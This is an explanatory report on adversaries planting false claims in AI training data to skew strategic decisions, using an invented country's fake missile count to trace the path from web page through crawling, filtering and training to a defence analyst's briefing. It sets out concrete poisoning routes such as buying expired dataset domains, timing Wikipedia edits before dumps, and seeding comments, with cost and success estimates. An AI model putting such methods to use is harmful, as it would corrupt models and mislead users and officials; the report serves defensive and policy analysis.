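# Strategic decisions based on false information that adversaries plant in AI training data

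## How public web text reaches an AI model's answers

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of existing text, most of it from the public web. Almost anyone can publish on the web, so a government or other group that wants models to give false answers can put false text where developers are likely to collect it. Security researchers use the term "data poisoning" for placing text in a model's training data to change what the model does or says.

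Government definitions are similar to this one. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, applies the term to any attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, lists the intentional insertion of inaccurate or misleading information as one form. It warns that poisoning can damage decision-making, among other things.

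This report is about strategic decisions, which have large, lasting and hard-to-reverse consequences for a state or major organisation. Examples include whether to use force, impose sanctions, join an alliance or make a very large investment. A government that cancels an air-defence programme because of a wrong figure may need a decade to rebuild it, whereas a minister who quotes the same figure in an interview can correct it the next day.

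### One false claim, from web page to briefing

Suppose that Norland, an invented country, owns about 400 medium-range missiles but wants its neighbours to think it owns 40. A neighbour that believes the lower number may put off buying interceptors. Norland's propaganda office publishes the false figure on defence blogs that it secretly owns, posts it in comments under other people's articles, and adds it to an encyclopedia entry. Because missile stocks are secret, reliable sources publish little about them. This creates a data void, a topic on which unreliable sources dominate search results. Moderators and volunteer editors may delete the comments and the encyclopedia edit, but nobody moderates Norland's own blogs.

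A crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of pages, now has to find the text. Many training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl took two weeks and gathered 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. About a third of the addresses were new to the archive, though many of these will have been new pages on old sites. Commercial developers use the archive and also run their own crawlers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, lists Common Crawl and material that OpenAI's crawler collected between roughly 2018 and December 2025. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the equivalent document for Claude Opus 5, also lists Common Crawl and gives March 2024 to July 2026 as the period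 for Anthropic's crawler.

Both companies describe crawlers that respect paywalls and robots.txt, a file in which a site owner tells crawlers which pages not to visit. These restrictions would not keep out Norland's pages, because Norland does not object to collection. Its pages could still go uncollected if no crawler happens to visit them.

The crawler saves raw HTML, the code behind a page, and extraction software reduces it to plain text by discarding menus and other clutter. Developers choose this software for the quality of the resulting model. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to build training sets, compared three extraction methods and found that the choice changed the model's benchmark score by at least 2.5 points. Extraction also determines which planting methods can work. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026)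 simulated planting text in reader comments and automated advertisements. Most of the comments survived extraction, but the advertisements did not, because an ad loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and crawlers like Common Crawl's save the page without running them.

Developers then filter the pages. Graf and colleagues, for example, used the filters behind Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models. Simple rules remove pages from blocklisted addresses, pages of unsuitable length, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition. A language filter keeps a page only if a classifier gives it a probability above 0.65 of being English and the text contains at least two very common English words. Another classifier scores the page for quality, and the page stays if its score exceeds the threshold for its topic. Developers also remove duplicates, which improves the variety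 of the data and reduces memorization, a model's ability to reproduce a training text nearly word for word when given its opening.

A thousand identical Norland articles would therefore shrink to one or a few, and a garbled machine translation would probably fail the quality score. A fluent article that Norland's staff have reworded for each site is much more likely to get through. None of these steps checks whether a sentence is true. The filters judge whole documents, as Graf and colleagues point out, and were not designed to detect planted text. The NSA calls removing inaccurate and malicious material at web scale "a best-effort endeavor".

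Whatever survives goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The training software shows the model a passage and, at each position, computes a penalty:

loss = −log P(next token | preceding tokens)

During training, the model predicts each token (a word or word fragment) from the text before it, and software computes a penalty that is larger when the model gave the actual token a lower probability. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty. If a page gives the false figure "40" after the words "Norland's missile stock stands at about", and the model gave "40" a probability of 1%, the penalty is 4.6 (using natural logarithms). Raising the probability to 2% cuts it to 3.9. Training on more pages with the false figure tends to raise the probability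 of "40", while training on pages with other figures tends to lower it.

Competing text is the main thing that can stop the claim here. The amount of other text on Norland's missiles probably matters more than the total size of the training data, and in a data void there may be very little. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pretraining on 5.9 trillion tokens, of which one 500-word article would make up about a nine-billionth, but most of those tokens have nothing to do with Norland. Text also counts for more if it is included in Olmo 3's second stage, which uses 100 billion tokens, a mix of the developers' highest-quality pretraining data and material for particular tasks. An article in that mix makes up a share 59 times larger than in the main corpus, so a fake good enough to look like high-quality data has an extra advantage.

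A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers use post-training to turn it into an assistant. In the usual sequence, as NIST describes it, the model first learns from examples of good answers written by people. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer trains it towards the kind they prefer. Anthropic reports "substantial post-training" for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a September 2026 model. Post-training may teach a model to express doubt about military secrets or to decline to guess. It can also weaken what the model learned earlier, as Graf and colleagues found for planted brand preferences in small models. But it does not involve anyone checking and correcting everything the model has learned about missiles.

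Some months later, an analyst in the neighbouring defence ministry asks an AI assistant how many medium-range missiles Norland has. The assistant may decline to answer, give a range, or search the web and find a better source. If it answers "about 40", the analyst may put the number in a briefing for the official who decides on the interceptors. The analyst may still drop the number if an intelligence estimate contradicts it or a colleague asks where it came from. If neither happens, the official sees the figure in a government document, with no sign that it came from a blog.

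### The chain of conditions

The risk depends on seven things happening in order. Someone plants the claim, a crawler collects it, the filters keep it, the model learns it, the model repeats it to a user, the user believes it, and someone with authority acts on it. The last step counts only if the official decides differently because of the claim. For example, if a government had already dropped the interceptors for lack of money, Norland's blogs did not cause that decision.

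Graf and colleagues write the early links as a product of conditional probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The chance that planted text on a given page enters the training data is the chance that an adversary can place it there, multiplied by the chance that crawling and extraction then pick it up and the chance that it gets through the filters. This calculation can't simply be extended to the chance that the text influences an official, because it applies to a single page and the later steps depend on the claim, the model, the question and the reader.

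The difference matters because an adversary can buy more pages. If each attempt has a chance p of getting into the training set and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts gets in is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a thousand, slightly below what Graf and colleagues estimate for a comment attempted on a random page, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that rejects one Norland article will tend to reject similar ones, and a single surviving page may be too little for a model to learn from. Still, more pages help the adversary at the start of the chain in a way they don't at the end, where one sceptical colleague can stop the false claim from influencing a decision.

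Researchers have studied parts of this chain with quite different methods, and each method takes some of the links for granted.

| Kind of evidence | Links it tests | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurements of the data pipeline | Collecting, keeping | Whether a model learns the text |
| Training experiments | Learning, repeating | Whether the text would have reached the training set |
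| Searches of web archives | Planting, collecting | Whether a developer's filters kept the text |
| Tests of chatbots | Repeating | Whether the answer came from training or from a web search |
| Decision experiments | Believing, acting | Whether planted text would have produced the false advice |
| Reported cases | Any link, in principle | Often, what caused the false answer |

Strong claims about the whole path from planted text to a model's answers often rest on evidence for only part of it. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) concludes that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but also describes attacks on the training stages of language models as "largely theoretical" for deployed models. The two statements are consistent if the first is about people planting text and about poisoning of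 other systems, and the second is about planted text changing what a deployed language model has learned.

### Training and retrieval

Norland can reach the analyst faster through retrieval. Many assistants look up documents when a user asks a question, usually by web search, and answer from them as well as from their training. If the search brings up one of Norland's blogs, the assistant can repeat the figure on the day the blog publishes it. The claim bypasses the filters and the training, and the model's parameters don't change. NIST therefore treats control over training data and control over the documents a model receives at run time as separate attacker capabilities.

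Text takes longer to reach a model's answers through training, though the delay has become short. OpenAI says it last collected data for GPT-5.5 in February 2026 and released the model in Europe on 23 April. Anthropic collected some of the data for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the month it released the model.

The larger difference is how long the falsehood lasts. A retrieved falsehood will normally disappear from answers once the host takes the page down, or the search provider blocks the site or stops ranking the page. When a model learns a falsehood in training, it is spread across the model's parameters, and deleting the blog changes neither the model nor the copies that crawlers have already stored. Those copies can be old, as OpenAI's collection period shows.

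A developer can completely remove a learned falsehood by retraining the model without the planted text, either from scratch or from a version saved before it was trained on that text. This is expensive, and the developer must first find the text. NIST also describes approximate unlearning, which adjusts the model's existing parameters to reduce the influence of particular data but offers weaker guarantees. Training the model on corrections, or having it rely on trusted documents for a sensitive topic, may hide the falsehood without erasing it.

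Replacing the model may not solve the problem either, because its successor may learn from the same archived pages. OpenAI also produced some of GPT-5.5's training data with earlier models, including GPT-5.4, and NSA warns that inaccurate material that compromises one model can also compromise any model built on it. A false figure could therefore, in principle, pass from one generation to the next. This is an inference from how developers make their data, not a finding about any particular claim.

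It is hard to tell from outside whether a chatbot learned a claim in training or found it through a web search while answering. This problem arises with claims from the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages and attract few human readers. Testing the model with its search function switched off removes the ambiguity.

### What counts as a planted falsehood

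The figure "40" could also have several innocent causes. For example, a journalist may have misread 400 as 40. The journalist's sentence and its effect on a model could be identical to Norland's, and an official who reads "40" is equally misled either way. Only the intention differs, which is why NSA separates deliberate manipulation from unintentional data errors.

The model may also have made the number up. Language models produce fluent text whether or not their training data contained an answer, and they tend to guess badly about secret quantities that little has been written about. An investigator can search web archives for the claim. A copy archived before the model's cut-off date shows that the model could have learned the claim, though not that it did.

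State propaganda written for human readers is the hardest material to distinguish from text planted for AI models. State-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected, reaches training sets through the same crawlers as everything else, whether or not anyone had AI models in mind. The narrower term "LLM grooming" means mass-publishing propaganda so that language models will learn or retrieve it. According to Hershkovitz, older influence operations need people to see the manipulated content, whereas poisoned data can affect a user who never sees the original. One article can serve both purposes, and its wording seldom shows which the publisher intended. Finding that models have absorbed state media is therefore good evidence that they can learn a government's line but only weak evidence that the government was targeting them.

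Some poisoning trains a hidden behaviour into a model that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, called a trigger. Trigger-free poisoning instead changes the model's ordinary answers. Norland's plan is trigger-free because the analyst will ask about missiles in everyday words. Results for one kind of poisoning do not automatically apply to the other, because an attacker can choose a trigger so rare that no other text in the training data competes with it, whereas a false figure has to outweigh whatever else the training data contains on the subject.

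### Who might plant text, and what they need

States are the most obvious actors to plant false information that affects strategic decisions. Hershkovitz also lists state-aligned groups, criminals, corporate competitors, insiders and actors with few resources. What they gain depends on whose behaviour they want to change. Norland hides its strength so that a neighbour will delay rearming. A weaker state might exaggerate its arsenal to deter an attack, and a third country might exaggerate that arsenal to provoke one. A company could disparage a rival's product before a large government purchase. Graf and colleagues distinguish this aim of influencing users through a model's answers from the aim of damaging the model itself, for example by making it respond with nonsense on certain topics.

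Such an adversary needs little access. Graf and colleagues assume someone with the same web access as any member of the public and no inside access to the developer's code, data or model. This adversary can also run published filtering tools on a draft to see whether it would pass, which is easier against open projects such as Olmo 3 than against companies that keep their filters private.

An adversary can get false information into a dataset more reliably by buying web domains the dataset already includes. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. NSA estimates that enough control for effective poisoning would cost roughly $1,000 in many instances and as little as $60 in one, although the datasets it names for this attack pair images with captions, while language models learn mostly from text collections.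 Editing Wikipedia at the right time requires no purchase. Wikipedia publishes copies of its content twice a month on a known schedule, so an edit made shortly before a copy is taken can be included before volunteers notice it. NSA cites an estimate that such edits could affect as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia.

Post-training data is smaller and more selective than pretraining data, so each planted example could have more effect. But the adversary usually has to gain access to the training process, for instance as one of the many people who write or rate answers. An adversary might also plant false information through conversations with ChatGPT, since OpenAI may train on them, subject to users' privacy settings.

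An outside adversary cannot choose which pages a developer collects or see what the developer's filters remove. Norland's propaganda office would learn whether its effort had worked only after the developer released the model, by asking the assistant the analyst's question.

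## How planted falsehoods differ from copyright harm

Most lawsuits over AI training concern copyright. Authors and publishers complain that developers copied their work without permission or payment. Planted falsehoods get into training data through the same copying, often by the same crawlers, but they harm different people, and most remedies for copyright harm do nothing about them.

Suppose a newspaper near Norland investigates for months and correctly reports that Norland has about 400 missiles. A developer copies the article into its training data without permission, along with Norland's blog post, which falsely gives the figure as 40. The newspaper may lose readers and licence fees, even though its article made the model more accurate. Norland loses nothing, because it published the post so that developers would copy it. The post harms the analyst who later gets the wrong number from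 the model, and the people whom the missing interceptors would have protected.

| | Copyright harm | Planted falsehood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who suffers | The author or publisher | The user, and people affected by the user's decision |
| Is the text true? | It may be, and the claim doesn't depend on it | No, or it misleads |
| Does the publisher want it copied? | Usually only with permission or payment | Yes |
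| When the harm happens | When the developer copies the work, or when answers replace it | When someone believes the answer and acts on it |
| Who can detect it | The author, who knows the work | Someone who knows or looks up the right answer |
| When detection still helps | Often years later | Mainly before the decision |
| Who could sue | The copyright owner | Perhaps a person the claim defamed, or a user who lost money |
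| What remedy fits | Permission, payment, damages | Removing the text, correcting the answer, checking the claim before acting |

A developer can infringe copyright even if no user ever sees the copied text. The start-up ROSS Intelligence trained a legal search tool on material made from editors' summaries of court decisions in Westlaw, a rival research service. ROSS never showed the summaries to its users, but a US appeals court still ruled against it in September 2026, according to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*. Norland's figure, in contrast, does no damage if nobody asks the model about missiles.

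Authors can also detect the harm more easily, because they know their own work and can look for it in a model's answers. The analyst has nothing to compare "about 40" with. It looks like any other answer, so only someone who already knows the correct figure would notice the error.

Still, it is hard to prove in either case that a developer trained on a particular text. Like Company, a Hungarian website operator, sued Google over the use of its articles in the Gemini chatbot. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, an adviser to the EU's highest court found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the articles. The European Publishers Council replied in *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026) that publishers often lack the information to show whether a developer used their work,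 so missing evidence doesn't mean that no use occurred. A defence ministry that suspects a planted claim lacks the same kind of information, and may have only weeks before it must decide.

### Copyright law on AI training in late 2026

In the United States, the main dispute is over fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. None of these factors is about accuracy. The closest is the nature of the work, which favoured ROSS partly because the Westlaw summaries were more factual than fictional. But under that factor, a false missile report would count as factual writing just as a true one would.

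US law is unsettled on whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. The US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some such training would be fair use and some would not, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). In June 2025, a federal judge in California found in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that downloading and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 works. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026).

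Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, another California judge ruled for Meta in a case brought by thirteen authors. The judge found that the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that Meta's models would flood the market for their books, but also wrote that such copying would often be illegal. The court in the ROSS case ruled against the developer but stressed that its tool could not generate original text, which sets it apart from chatbots. OpenAI asked a New York court in September 2026 to rule that training on news articles is fair use, and The Rio Times had found no decision by 5 November.

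The judges also disagree about lost licence fees. The appeals court counted harm to a possible market for licensing the summaries as training data, but both California judges refused to count this kind of loss (Baker Botts, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026). How courts resolve this could decide how much developers pay for good text, but it would not affect how they treat false text that its publisher gives away.

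EU law has a specific exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. In the Like Company case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised in November 2026 that this exception generally covers training language models. The developer must have lawful access to the text, and the rights holder must not have opted out, according to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026). Szpunar's opinion does not bind the court, which had not yet ruled when he gave it.

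Szpunar was stricter about chatbots that retrieve articles while answering a question. In his view, they can infringe a publisher's rights if they recognisably reuse an article's wording or bypass a paywall. But the rights do not cover the "mere facts" in an article (Landauro and Foo, 2026, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*).

The two harms differ most clearly in whether they depend on wording or on facts. A developer can lower its copyright risk by making a chatbot paraphrase articles. Paraphrasing doesn't make Norland's claim less harmful, because "Norland has around 40 missiles" misleads the analyst as much as the blog's original sentence did. A test for copied passages would also miss the paraphrased claim.

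### Why permission and payment don't stop an adversary

Copyright gives authors the right to refuse use of their work, and most proposed remedies make that right easier to exercise. Publishers can opt out, put articles behind a paywall or negotiate a licence. Norland has no reason to do any of this. Its blogs are open to every crawler and carry no opt-out, so they meet both of the EU conditions that Szpunar described. Norland could also publish a notice permitting every AI company to train on its posts. On copyright grounds alone, these pages would be among the safest a developer could collect.

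Requiring developers to pay for text would not help either. If they had to pay every site they copied, they would be paying Norland for its propaganda. If publishers set their own fees, accurate text could be more expensive than false text, because the newspaper would need to cover the cost of its reporters while Norland would charge nothing.

The ROSS ruling adds to this incentive. The court noted that ROSS could have used court opinions, which are free to copy, but chose the Westlaw summaries because they were easier to use. National Law Review advises developers to consider unprotected sources where available. This advice is sensible for case law, where the free source is also the authoritative one, but the free sources on secret missile stocks may be the blogs.

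Damages work poorly for a different reason. A court can compensate an author years after the copying, and the *Bartz* settlement did this for books Anthropic had already downloaded. But money paid later can't give a country the interceptors it needed during a war. The developer also pays copyright damages to the owner of the text, and here the owner is Norland. An order to delete unlicensed copies would make matters worse, because it would remove the newspaper's article and leave the blog post.

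### Suing the people who plant false text

Other areas of law may apply to the planter. *Turning Fake Data into Fake News*, by Tomlinson, Patterson and Torrance, examines which claims American courts could apply to people who seed training sets with false information. It starts from an 1897 lecture in which Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a Supreme Court justice, advised anyone who wanted to understand the law and nothing else to view it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the consequences it lets him predict. The paper uses this idea to argue that lawyers should anticipate how people will manipulate training data. Asking what a planter would have to fear from each of the paper's proposals is also a good way to test them.

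Fraud fits the conduct best. The plaintiff must show that the planter knowingly misstated an important fact, intending to deceive, and that the plaintiff justifiably relied on the statement and suffered harm as a result. Norland knows its figure is false, but Tomlinson and colleagues expect intent and causation to be hard to prove. The neighbour would have to trace the chatbot's answer to Norland's pages and rule out a journalist's error or a number the model made up. Norland could also argue that a government is not justified in relying on an unchecked chatbot answer to buy or cancel weapons.

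Libel and slander law covers false statements that damage a reputation, so it might help a missile manufacturer if a rival planted a false claim that the manufacturer's interceptors fail in tests. But many strategic falsehoods defame nobody, including a false count of Norland's missiles, an invented troop withdrawal or a fake treaty clause.

Nuisance law usually covers interference with a neighbour's enjoyment of their property. Tomlinson and colleagues compare planted text that drowns out accurate information to a loud stereo that drowns out the birdsong around someone's cabin, though they concede that the analogy is imperfect. In a nuisance case, a court can order someone to stop the interference or repair the damage, and an order to take down the blogs would help the neighbour more than money. They also consider claims for misusing or interfering with someone's property, for instance against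 an investor who seeds training data to promote his own investments. These claims require a court to treat access to accurate information, or the contents of a training set, as property.

Because none of these claims fits well, the article proposes a new one, "data defamation". It would apply when someone deliberately puts false or defamatory information into a training set, a developer trains a model on it, and the model's resulting false output harms a person or group. The claim would cover economic and other harms as well as damaged reputations, so Norland's missile figure could qualify. But the person suing would still have to connect the output to the planted text. The claim also wouldn't cover a chatbot that found the same blog through a live web search, because nobody would have trained a model on it.

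Someone in the United States who plants falsehoods could also invoke the First Amendment, which protects a good deal of false speech. Tomlinson and colleagues cite *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which five justices agreed that the amendment generally protects lies about subjects such as history and the social sciences. They suggest that national security might justify restrictions in serious cases. Their article is best read as a list of arguments that lawyers could try, because it cites no case in which a court held anyone liable for planting text in training data, and they disclose that ChatGPT contributed substantially to the writing.

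The biggest obstacle is that governments may be the most dangerous planters. States are largely immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts, and the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act preserves that immunity for most claims based on libel or deceit. Norland's staff could stay at home, beyond the reach of foreign courts. An official there who thought like Holmes's bad man would worry more about sanctions or exposure than about a civil suit. A company that planted lies about a competitor would have more to fear from a suit, since a court could seize its assets and its rival could show a measurable loss.

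### Suing the developer

The developer is easier to find than the planter and has more money, but its fault is less clear. It normally doesn't know the text is false, so a fraud claim against it would be weak. A defamation claim would again need someone whose reputation had suffered.

A person who sues over a model's false statement may still lose. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT gave a journalist the false information that a lawsuit accused the host of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the company warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the answer. Nobody had planted the accusation, but the court's reasoning would also help a developer whose model had repeated a planted falsehood, at least if the person who saw the falsehood had checked it.

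Negligence might suit strategic harm better, because it doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. A user would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused their loss. The case would be stronger if the chatbot kept repeating the figure after someone had warned the developer about Norland's blogs, and weaker if the bad decision was the first sign that the figure was false.

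Szpunar proposed a similar test for copyright. According to Society for Computers & Law, he would hold a chatbot provider responsible for infringing answers if they are part of its business model or if it has failed to take credible and effective measures against them. Lawmakers could write a comparable rule for false answers, but a developer would find it harder to follow. Software can find copied wording by comparing an answer with an article, but the developer needs a trustworthy number to find a false missile count, and even the neighbour's intelligence service may not have one.

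### Where the two problems overlap

The contrast is weaker in how developers collect and document their data. A developer that collects everything it can and keeps poor records cannot tell a novelist whether it used her book, or a ministry whether it used Norland's blogs. It also cannot remove all of those blogs once someone has identified who owns them. In the ROSS case, the court attributed the copying by ROSS's contractors to ROSS, so National Law Review advises developers to demand provenance, licences and warranties from the companies that sell them data. The same paperwork would help trace a planted claim, but it would not show that the claim was false.

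Removing an author's name from a text can also contribute to both harms. *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (Weld, 2026) reports that in December 2026 a US appeals court revived two media companies' claims that OpenAI had taken their articles to train ChatGPT and removed the copyright information, which typically includes a work's title and author. Publishers want this information kept so that they get credit and can enforce their rights. For an investigator, the name on an article may be the first clue that a propaganda office wrote it.

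Public disclosure also helps with both problems to a limited extent. Since 2 August 2025, the EU has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

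The neighbour's defence ministry can learn from such a summary that a developer used Common Crawl and when the developer's own crawler was running, but not whether one blog post got through the filters. Norland can read the summary too, and may learn which public sources are worth targeting and how recently the developer was collecting data. A confidential record that the developer shares with a trusted investigator would avoid some of this risk, but it would be less useful to an author deciding whether to sue.

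Planted falsehoods are hardest to distinguish from copyright harm when artists poison their own work. Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago built *Nightshade* (2023), a tool that makes small changes to an image's pixels. People see the same picture, but a model that trains on it learns a false association, for instance between the word "dog" and images of cats. In their experiments, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt an image generator's response to a particular prompt. They proposed the tool as a last defence against companies that ignore requests not to copy.

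The artist uses the same basic technique as Norland for a nearly opposite purpose. Norland's plan works only if developers copy its text, while the artist wants them to stop or ask first, and the poison works best as a deterrent if they know about it. A developer can avoid the artist's poison entirely by respecting the artist's wishes, but respecting publishers' wishes doesn't protect it from Norland. The artist's poison also causes mistakes that users can see, such as a cat when they asked for a dog, while the analyst cannot see that 40 should be 400.

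But the law may struggle to separate them. An artist who uses *Nightshade* deliberately puts misleading data into a training set so that a model will produce wrong output. This is close to what Tomlinson and colleagues call data defamation. A court or legislature that adopted their proposal would have to decide whether protecting one's own work is a defence, and what happens if a user is harmed as a result.

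### How publishers' blocking changes the available text

Copyright disputes could also indirectly increase the influence of planted text. Publishers who object to unpaid training often use robots.txt to ask AI crawlers to stay away. If reliable sites do this more than unreliable ones, a developer that obeys the requests will collect a larger share of its text from unreliable sites.

Reputable news sites bar AI crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, selected using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news outlets. The study checked each site's robots.txt file from seven regions of the world for rules about 63 AI crawlers, including Common Crawl's. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and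 9.1% of the misinformation ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site. Misinformation sites were also more likely to have no file, which crawlers may treat as permission. As a share of all working sites, the figures are about 58% and 7%.

The researchers also checked older copies of these files in the Internet Archive. The share of reputable sites barring an AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler, to 50% in January 2024 and nearly 60% in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, it rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

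But robots.txt is only a request, and some sites also refuse to send pages to crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this by requesting home pages under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. They found that 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot, while 18.0% and 10.2%, respectively, refused the other crawler. The gap between the two groups in what crawlers can reach may therefore be smaller than their robots.txt files suggest.

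Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found a similar pattern for a single crawler. They checked whether the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets barred GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to gather training data. Overall, 34.2% of the outlets barred it, but the share was 55.4% among those rated high for factual reporting, 8.4% among those rated mixed and 3.7% among those rated low. These ratings also came from Media Bias/Fact Check, so any errors in its judgments could affect both studies.

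Blocking is even more common among the largest news sites. In January 2026, the PR platform Buzzstream checked the 50 biggest news sites in the UK and the 50 biggest in the US, almost 100 after removing duplicates. It found that 79% blocked at least one crawler used for training and 71% blocked at least one used for live retrieval (Tobitt, 2026, *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training*).

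NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found a lower figure in September 2024. Brewster, Fishman and Glick (2024), in *AI Chatbots Are Blocked by 67% of Top News Sites*, checked the 500 news sites with the most engagement for rules against seven crawlers. Of the 414 sites that NewsGuard rated high-quality, 67% barred at least one crawler. Only 23 sites were rated low-quality, and 21 of them (91%) allowed all seven. NewsGuard licenses its data to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in concern about their sources.

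These percentages don't form a single trend, because each count covers different sites and crawlers. They are also most informative about English-language news. The Reuters Institute examined the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries and found that 48% blocked OpenAI's crawlers at the end of 2023. The share was 79% in the United States but 20% in Mexico and Poland. The effect of blocking on a question about Norland may therefore depend heavily on which country's newspapers cover it.

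Blocking could turn a minority of false pages into a slight majority. Suppose 100 news pages give the correct figure of 400 and 50 give the false figure of 40. If blocking makes 55.4% of the accurate pages and 3.7% of the false ones unavailable, as in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results, about 45 accurate pages and 48 false ones remain, even though Norland hasn't published anything new. This assumes that crawlers obey every request and that the developer has no other source for the pages.

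Neither assumption is safe. Developers may still hold copies from before a site began blocking. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset of educational pages from Common Crawl, and found that more than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from domains that barred Common Crawl from the same pages by August 2025. A developer may also have a licence. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* were among the papers that admitted OpenAI's crawlers while barring others.

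Crawlers can also ignore the requests, since compliance is voluntary. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite studies in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed robots.txt, but Brewster and colleagues write that ClaudeBot and Perplexity's crawler have been known to ignore it. Even a crawler that follows robots.txt may collect a page if the publisher made a typo in the file. Tobitt notes that developers can also get articles from other companies that scraped them.

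The best test is therefore to look inside a dataset. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did this with FineWeb, a cleaned English collection drawn from Common Crawl. The share of text from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% in the first release from 2020 to 0.26% in the 2025 release. Blocking could explain this, but so could other changes in the web or in Common Crawl's coverage. Another measure of quality rose: the share of text that a classifier scored as educational went from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. Commercial developers don't publish their datasets, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the training data for ChatGPT or Claude.

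Not every misinformation site is a planter. The category includes sites run by conspiracy theorists, sellers of fake cures and partisans who believe what they publish. NewsGuard's low-quality group also included MSNBC, a large American news channel, which barred all seven crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues suggest that some misinformation sites allow AI crawlers because their owners don't know they can restrict them or lack the technical skill to do so. Fox News, *The Independent* and Politico all admitted every crawler in Buzzstream's count, so allowing crawlers is not a sign of bad intent among well-known outlets either. A propaganda network such as Pravda has an obvious reason to admit crawlers, but showing that this is its motive requires separate evidence.

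Licensing can reverse some of this loss. A developer that pays newspapers gets their text back, knows who supplied it and can ask them for corrections. On a widely reported subject, this adds accurate reporting to the training data, which can help counter a planted claim. The benefit goes mainly to developers that can afford the deals, and less to open projects that rely on free web data. But if none of the newspapers has written about Norland's missiles, licensing their entire archives adds nothing that contradicts the blogs.

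## Estimates of how much planted text reaches a training set

Researchers have estimated how likely text such as Norland's false figure is to reach a training set. They do this without attacking a live model, either by looking for weak points in existing datasets or by inserting text into saved web pages and running the pages through the software that developers use.

Hundreds of earlier papers assumed that an attacker could change the training data and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an outsider could get anything into a large dataset. It found that an outsider could change the content at a web address after a dataset lists it, or edit Wikipedia just before Wikipedia copies its articles. The $60 and 6.5% figures that NSA repeats come from this paper.

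### Web addresses whose content changes

Many image datasets list only web addresses and captions, because copyright, privacy and storage costs discourage their maintainers from distributing the images. Users may download the images years later, when some of the domains have expired and are for sale.

Carlini and colleagues checked ten such datasets in 2022. A buyer could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images for $1,000, depending on the dataset, and at least 0.01% for $60 a year. In LAION-400M, a collection of 408 million images, 0.01% is about 41,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

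The researchers bought six domains from each dataset to see whether people still downloaded the images. Their server returned only error messages, and they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the method, and found none.

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six datasets now include a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. But the check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. For this reason, LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional. Three large datasets released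 after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

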